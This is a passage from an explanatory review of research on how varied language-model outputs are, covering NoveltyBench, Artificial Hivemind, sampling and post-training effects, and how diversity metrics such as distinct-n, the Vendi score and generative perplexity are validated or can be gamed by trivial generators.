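| Two perfect answers, the other one appearing last | 2 | 2.54 |
| Two perfect answers, the other one appearing second | 2 | 4.03 |
| Ten different answers of quality 3 | 10 | 3.00 |
| Ten different perfect answers | 10 | 10.00 |

A model that always gives the same excellent answer thus scores below one that gives ten different poor ones. This result depends on p, the assumed patience of users. If p were 0.5, ten copies of a perfect answer would score 5.0, and if p were zero they would score 10, because only the first answer would count. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how patient real users are, and they acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't address how much variety users want.

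### Models of 2024 and early 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models, all trained to act as assistants. These are the averages for two families of open models, whose sizes are public, and for some closed ones:

| Model | distinct_10 | utility_10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 6.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 4.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 7.74 | 2.81 |
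| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 6.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 3.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 4.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.04 | 2.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.76 | 2.36 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family often give less varied answers. In both open families, the smallest model gave the largest number of different answers, but the number didn't fall steadily with size, since the largest Llama gave more than the 70-billion-parameter one. The smallest Llama also had the lowest utility in its family, so many of its different answers must have been poor.

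All the counts may be too high by one. The official NoveltyBench leaderboard gives GPT-4o mini 3.65 different answers. The UK government's Inspect Evals project re-ran the benchmark on this model in December 2025 and got 2.62, citing 2.65 as the paper's figure. The two published figures differ by exactly one, which suggests a counting error. If the error affects every model, their order stays the same, but they are all more repetitive than the table shows.

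To compare the models with people, eight of the researchers each answered the 100 prompts the team had written. Their answers varied more than those of most leading models. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper all recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. But this compares a group of people with a single model, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, one person would probably repeat the same answer too.

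### Asking for another answer

In these tests, the models answered each time without seeing their earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried three other ways of getting variety from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Rewording the prompt each time and adding a standing instruction to give unique answers each helped only slightly. Asking for a different answer, with the previous ones still in the conversation, made all three models' answers about as varied as those of the eight people. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro also exceeded the people's utility score.

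Suppose a model recommends one car 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each. Ten independent samples include about two different cars on average, since 1 + 10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 1.96. If the model instead excludes each car already recommended and rescales the remaining probabilities, ten requests in one conversation produce ten different cars.

Sampling therefore misleads here in a way that it didn't in translation. The ten samples correctly show what ten separate users would get from the same prompt, but they make the model look as if it has little else to offer, which a single recommendation would not do. The model also learned how to respond to other inputs, and a conversation that contains its earlier answers is a different input.

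Varying the context given to a model can also increase the number of different answers. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports that doing so raised GPT-4o mini's distinct score on NoveltyBench by 28%.

### Newer models

NoveltyBench scores for current models are scarce. A comparison of creativity tests in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gives none for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The nearest substitute is *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which also counts functionally different answers among ten samples. GPT-6-Sol averaged 3.67 such answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 3.58 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 2.30.

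These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because Tan and colleagues used their own 1,000 prompts and had a language model group the answers. Their prompts should also have favored variety. They kept a prompt only if a language model's five trial answers to it had an entropy above 1.4 bits, which requires at least three different answers, with none appearing more than twice.

Across six models and five memory systems, the memory that assistants keep about users cut the number of different answers by 25% on average. With memory, about 34% of prompts got the same answer all ten times, compared with about 6% without it. A tester who samples a model without its memory may therefore overestimate the variety that a regular user sees.

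### Similar answers within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from each of 25 models, and measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

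Jiang and colleagues used a nucleus threshold of 0.9, which made their sampling less random than ancestral sampling, although they describe it as maximally aggressive.

It's also unclear how similar answers to the same question should be. Answers to different questions had a similarity of about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all pairs of answers to the same question in one of the original experiments. Some convergence remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with different questions suggests.

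The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The models' answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed 2,150 of the original answers and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The models concentrated heavily on one idea, but sampling also produced many rare metaphors, which made up the rest of the answers.

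Neither team has a human baseline, and people have also long compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

They also reworded the prompts, for example by asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The embeddings spread out much more, but the effective number of ideas (e raised to the entropy) rose only from 3.34 to about 4, an increase that could be due to chance. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that asking for originality does little.

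### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore variety

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, looked for the cause in the probabilities of 14 models. They report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. They define validity as the total probability of the valid answers, and measure variety among those answers by

diversity = e^H / |V|

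where |V| is the number of valid answers and H is their entropy after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Diversity is 1 if all valid answers are equally likely.

Suppose a question has ten valid one-token answers. The model gives its favorite 90% and each of the others 1%, and 10,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling:

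| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favorite answer | 90% | 8% |
| Nine other valid answers together | 9% | 8% |
| Invalid tokens together | 1% | 84% |
| Diversity of the valid answers | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The valid answers become more equally likely, but most outputs are now nonsense, because each invalid token gains a little probability and there are very many of them.

Cutting off the tail solves this only if valid tokens rank above invalid ones. They did when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, so keeping exactly as many top tokens as there were valid ones allowed perfect validity and diversity. In open-ended writing, valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking, so any cutoff either lost valid tokens or admitted invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, with such mixing, a cutoff strict enough to keep nearly all outputs valid can reach only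 some of the valid outputs, and that this share shrinks exponentially with the number of steps where tokens are mixed. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better.

The measure treats every valid answer as equally desirable. That is right when a user asks for a random city or digit, but doubtful when a user asks for a car recommendation, because a good model should favor better cars.

### Whether post-training causes the narrowing

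Zhang and colleagues tested only models that had gone through post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, so their results can't show whether post-training narrowed the answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the same Llama models before and after different kinds of post-training. One kind, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example responses. Another, preference tuning, usually follows and raises the probability of responses that people or a reward model prefer.

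Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 programming tasks, which specified only the form of the input and left open what the program should do. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. The models also wrote stories for 100 prompts, and a language model judged the stories for quality and similarity.

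The table shows the change from supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning, in standard deviations (Cohen's d):

| | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Diversity, taking quality into account | +0.77 | +1.54 |

Preference tuning reduced variety when every output counted, but increased it when broken programs and bad stories counted little or not at all. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates. For example, one model might write 8 valid programs in 32 attempts, all different, while another writes 28 valid programs, 14 of them different. The second model produces more duplicates, but it gives a user 14 usable alternatives instead of 8.

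The program scores need some caution because Shypula and colleagues' pairwise formula, as printed, counts a working program and a broken one as different. A set of 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken programs would score 0.52, while 32 copies of the working program would score 0. The story scores show the same pattern, and their formula doesn't have this problem because it multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of both.

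So post-training seems to narrow what a model writes while making much more of it usable. Similarly, reinforcement learning on math problems raised the success rate with one attempt but added little or nothing with hundreds. Shypula and colleagues also found that larger models gave more usable variety, in contrast to the NoveltyBench results. The smallest Gemma also had the best utility score, so quality alone doesn't explain the disagreement, which probably also depends on the tasks and models.

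### Estimating the answers that haven't appeared

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimate how many new answers further sampling would turn up. To count the mathematical theorems a model can name, they asked it 30,000 times to name 20 theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged names that led to the same page, and counted how often each theorem appeared.

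The estimate relies on theorems that appeared only a few times. Suppose a theorem appears λ times on average in n queries, following a Poisson distribution. The chance that it is missing from the first n queries but appears in the next t × n is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)) = t × P(1) − t² × P(2) + t³ × P(3) − …

where P(s) is the chance of seeing it exactly s times in the first n queries. Adding this up over all theorems, and using n_s for the number of theorems seen exactly s times, gives the Good–Turing estimate of how many new ones will appear:

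t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

If 40 theorems appeared once, 20 twice and 10 three times, doubling the number of queries (t = 1) should reveal about 40 − 20 + 10 = 30 new theorems. But Li and colleagues extrapolate to t = 100, where the same formula gives an implausible 9.8 million. They use a smoothed version, which multiplies the term for n_s by the chance of at least s successes in k trials, each with probability 1/(t + 1), and drops all terms with s > k. With k = 6, the estimate falls to about 135.

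These are their results for three models, counting only results with "theorem" in their names:

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but the estimate reverses their order. The reversal depends on a long extrapolation, to t = 100. Li and colleagues tested their method by predicting hidden parts of the data, and the predictions were accurate, but only up to t = 3. At t = 100, the estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the counts. If five of the 20 theorems seen twice in the example had appeared only once, the estimate would rise from about 135 to 236.

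Li and colleagues chose t = 100 partly because the estimates level off at around t = 80. But the estimates would level off for any model, because with k = 6, the weights on n₁, n₂ and n₃ approach 6, −15 and 20 as t grows.

The estimate also covers only what the same prompt would eventually produce. Clearer instructions and requests for 20 theorems instead of 10 raised both the number of different theorems seen and the estimated total. In the tests of open-ended questions, the number of different answers varied just as much between prompts. In 1,000 answers to each question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 696 different uses for language models but 133 different dream jobs, while Gemini 1.5 Flash named three dream jobs.

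## Tests of the diversity measures themselves

The number of different answers, the average similarity of embeddings and the triangle score are each meant to measure how varied a set of outputs is. No true value exists to check them against, and a score that rises when wording varies may not reflect whether the meaning varies too. Researchers therefore test the scores, mostly on sets of outputs whose diversity they control.

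### Two tests with opposite results

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives two sets of replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The other includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The wording varies in both sets, but the replies in the second all give the same answer.

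To test a score, Tevet and Berant choose something that controls diversity, produce sets of outputs at different levels of it, and calculate the rank correlation between the level and the score. They did this in two ways:

- **Decoding test.** Language models wrote ten outputs per prompt at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. A good score should rise with temperature.
- **Content test.** Crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt with content as different as possible. They then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. A good score should be higher for the responses that differ in content.

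The table shows the correlations for ending a story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt, in that order. Distinct-n is the share of word sequences in a set that are unique. Sentence-BERT is a model that produces embeddings, which Tevet and Berant compared pair by pair. For the human ratings, ten other workers scored each set's diversity from 1 to 5.

| Score | Decoding test | Content test |
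|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.78 |

Distinct-n does best on the decoding test and worst on the content test. The correlations in the two columns are not quite on the same scale, because the content test has only two levels. A score without ties could separate those levels perfectly and still have a correlation of only about 0.87. The correlation for human ratings of story endings is therefore close to the maximum, and the best cutoff on those ratings sorted 95% of the sets correctly. For three-word prompts, the best cutoff on distinct-n sorted 68% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

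Distinct-n did better than chance partly because new content usually brings new words. Tevet and Berant controlled for this by selecting sets on which distinct-n had no correlation with content diversity. In a sample of these sets, Sentence-BERT scores still correlated with content diversity at 0.60 to 0.75, and human ratings at 0.70 to 0.84.

### Why tracking temperature proves little

Raising the temperature changes the wording, the meaning and the number of mistakes at once. In one test story, John sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, most endings are "It was a fire." At 1.1, one ending is "Several shells, the fire department came just in time." A score that only counted nonsense would also rise with temperature.

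Distinct-n tracks temperature better than people's ratings do, and Tevet and Berant conclude from this that temperature mostly changes form rather than content. Another of their experiments weakens this argument. When workers judged which of two sets was more diverse, their answers tracked the difference in temperature about as well as the automatic scores did, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.89. The ratings may have tracked temperature less well because people find it hard to rate one set in isolation.

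The results of the decoding test also depend on which setting varies. When Tevet and Berant varied k in top-k sampling instead of temperature, the correlation for distinct-n on story endings fell from 0.76 to 0.20.

In the content test, people judged the variety within a small set of responses better than any automatic score did. Chan and colleagues' earlier claim that people are poor at judging how far apart two sets of captions are concerns a harder task. Rating a whole set worked better than rating every pair in it, and cost about a third as much. Pilot tests showed that people mark down badly written sets, so the workers first rated the quality of one response and were then told to ignore quality. Sets of more than ten responses were too hard to judge, so human ratings can validate a score on small sets but can't replace it for hundreds of samples.

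### What counts as different depends on the task

NoveltyBench uses the same rule for every prompt to decide whether two responses are different. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts prompts into eight categories and sets a standard for each. Responses to a question with one right answer count as different only if their answers differ, while pieces of creative writing count as different if they differ in tone, genre or theme.

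Twenty-two people labeled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different. Half of them used their own sense of whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different, and the other half followed the written standard for the category. The two groups' majority labels had a correlation of 0.90, so the written standards largely match people's own judgment.

The next table compares automatic measures with the majority label of the annotators who had no written standard. The model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) each received the standard for the category.

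| Measure | All pairs | One right answer | Several right answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Model judges | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.87 |

The model judges did best overall, but the comparison favors them. They answer yes or no, as the annotators did, so they can reach a correlation of 1, while graded scores like vocabulary and embedding distance can't get much above 0.87 against a yes-or-no label. Embedding distance's correlation of 0.78 therefore understates how well it did, and on creative writing it beat two of the three judges.

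The NoveltyBench classifier also gives yes-or-no outputs, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. Zhang and colleagues built it after finding that BLEU, ROUGE and an embedding-based score all diverged from human judgments, and it had matched human labels on 79% of its own test pairs.

The choice of answers probably helped the judges too. Two thirds of the pairs came from prompts that told GPT-4o how to vary its answers, based on the same standards the judges later applied. Ordinary samples may differ in less obvious ways.

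The study is also small. Each category has 15 pairs from five prompts, so changing one or two labels could noticeably alter a correlation. All the answers came from one model, and Jain and colleagues chose short ones to save time. They dropped the math category because several annotators couldn't follow the solutions. Annotators agreed least about creative writing, at 74%. The results support telling a judge which differences matter, but they don't show how reliable such a judge would be on long texts.

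### The Vendi score

Once every pair in a set has a similarity, the usual next step is to take an average. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that estimates how many completely different items would be equally diverse. It works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Put the similarities between all n items in an n × n table, including each item's similarity to itself, and divide every entry by n.
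3. Find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which show how much of the set lies along each independent direction of variation. They add up to one.
4. Calculate the Vendi score, exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), which is e raised to the entropy of the eigenvalues.

Suppose three people suggest spaghetti, linguine and curry for dinner. The two pastas have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0 to curry. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, divided by three, are (1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6, (1 − 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.067 and 1/3. Their entropy is 0.853, so the score is e^0.853, or about 2.35 different dinners. If the pastas were identical, the score would be 1.89, and if they were unrelated, it would be 3.

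When every similarity is 0 or 1 and the items fall into separate groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the items. The Vendi score is then e raised to the discrete version of semantic entropy.

An average treats copies differently, as two sets of ten answers show:

| Ten answers | Average distance between pairs | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated answers, five copies of each | 0.56 | 2.0 |
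| Ten different answers, with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair | 0.50 | 5.3 |

The average rates the set of copies as more diverse. Friedman and Dieng found a real case of this among models that generate molecules. One produced many exact duplicates, but its molecules were dissimilar on average, so the average ranked it among the most diverse, while the Vendi score ranked it last.

How useful the Vendi score is depends on its measure of similarity. For photos from MS-COCO, Friedman and Dieng report a score of 4.88 for five human captions and about 3 for five captions from beam search. They compared the captions by shared word sequences, so 4.88 means that people seldom used the same phrases, though they may still have described the same things. They also warn that random noise can get a high score, and recommend reporting quality as well.

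*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting called the order to the Vendi Score. Low orders make the score more sensitive to rare items, and an infinite order makes it most sensitive to duplicates. The original score has an order of 1.

### Similar in meaning, different in style

*emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a software tool, compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. It used one embedding model for meaning and another for writing style.

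| | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, meaning | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Vendi score, style | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Average distance, meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Average distance, style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The human essays were far more varied in style but only slightly more varied in meaning. Scores for meaning and style come from different embeddings and can't be compared, so the 89.0 and 3.3 don't show that people vary more in meaning than in style.

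The scores for meaning are also weak evidence that the models had as many ideas as people. Both groups wrote about the same topics, and the topics alone supply much of the variety. If a model wrote one essay on each of 50 unrelated topics and copied each essay 16 times, its Vendi score would be 50. Comparing the essays within each topic would be a better test.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built series of five datasets with 10,000 items each. Within a series, only one of three things increased: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were from one another. They then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly.

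With artificial data, six measures had an average correlation of at least 0.9 for all three kinds of change, with little variation between runs, but none did with sentences from Wikipedia. Average distance, the most common choice, had only about half as high a correlation on those sentences as on artificial data. The best measure was graph entropy, which depends on how evenly each item's distances to the others are spread. Its average correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score.

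No measure responded to just one kind of change, so a higher score can't show whether a dataset has more topics or covers the same ones more evenly. Measures that used style embeddings couldn't detect differences in topic, and some results depended on which of two meaning embeddings was used. These datasets are much larger and broader than ten answers to one prompt, so the ranking of measures may not hold for such small samples.

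Graph entropy is also hard to interpret. For the meaning of the essays, it was 5539.1 for people and 5538.9 for models, and a reader can't tell from those numbers whether the difference matters.

### Word lists that score like trained models

Some tests of whole sets of samples rely on a score for each text separately. One example is generative perplexity, a common measure for diffusion language models, which start from masked or random text and revise many tokens at once. Their exact probabilities are usually impossible to compute, so researchers have another model, typically GPT-2, score their samples. If R(x) is the probability that GPT-2 gives a sample x of L tokens, then

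generative perplexity = exp(average of −ln R(x) / L)

Lower generative perplexity is supposed to be better. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) points out that a generator gets the best possible score by always writing GPT-2's most probable text of a given length, because an average over samples can't be better than the score of the best single text. If the scoring model knows only three texts, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then, ignoring length, always writing the first one scores 1/0.5 = 2, while a perfect copy of the scoring model scores about 2.8. Texts that are very probable under GPT-2 also tend to be repetitive loops.

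To guard against this, researchers also report unigram entropy, which measures how varied the tokens are within each text. It detects a text that repeats one word, but not a generator that writes the same varied text every time.

Franca and Tong demonstrated the problem with four generators that need no training:

- **Periodic** lists the most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again when it reaches the end of the list.
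- **Mirror** draws common tokens at random for the first half of the text, then repeats that half.
- **Phrase bank** strings together common five-token phrases at random.
- **Random tokens** draws each token independently from the most common ones.

These are some of the results for web text. Self-BLEU measures how much the samples overlap, and is 1 when they are all identical.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
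|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a trained model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M, a trained model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic, 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Random tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

Periodic beats Plaid on both of the usual measures, although every sample it produces is the same list of 400 tokens. On a set of news sentences, a 64-token version of Periodic scored 29.4 (lower is better), ahead of every trained model and real text, which scored 56.9.

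Periodic probably does well because GPT-2 can predict a list once the list has appeared in the text. Each sample is 1,024 tokens long, so it contains the list about two and a half times. If the repeats were perfectly predictable, the whole text would have a perplexity of 19.6 even if the first pass had a perplexity of about 2,000.

Franca and Tong say that all four generators match or beat trained models on both measures. This is overstated for web text, where Phrase bank and Random tokens have lower unigram entropy than every trained model in the comparison. Periodic and Mirror are enough to show that such generators can match or beat trained models on both measures.

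Self-BLEU detects Periodic but not Mirror, which repeats itself within each text. MAUVE gives all four a score near zero. Maximum mean discrepancy, which also compares generated texts with real ones, is less reliable. On the news sentences, it scored Mirror as closer to real text than five of the six trained models were.

### Checks for a new measure

A measure can be useful without measuring diversity of meaning. Semantic entropy predicts wrong answers, and the triangle score distinguishes model captions from human ones, but both could do so for other reasons. The failures above suggest more direct checks:

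1. **Rewording.** Have people reword one answer several times, and also write several answers with different content. The score should be clearly higher for the different content, even when both sets vary equally in wording. Distinct-n fails this check.
2. **Copies.** Replacing a copy with a new answer should never lower the score. Average distance can fail: in the set with five copies of each of two unrelated answers, replacing one copy with an answer half similar to both lowers the average slightly.
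3. **Known extremes.** Ten copies of one text should get the lowest possible score. This check might have caught the suspected counting error in NoveltyBench. A version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues gives GPT-4o 2.88 different answers instead of 3.88, and the other models' counts are also lower by one.
4. **Nonsense.** Test word lists, loops and random text alongside real models. Franca and Tong recommend checking that a new measure ranks such generators last. A pure diversity score can't be expected to do this for random text, so it needs a quality score beside it.
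5. **Human labels.** Compare the score with people's judgments on ordinary samples from the same kind of task, and state what counts as different. Report how often the best cutoff is right, because correlations for graded and yes-or-no measures have different maximums.
6. **Other settings.** Repeat the comparison with a different embedding or judge, and with more samples. If the ranking of two models changes, the score alone can't show which is more diverse.
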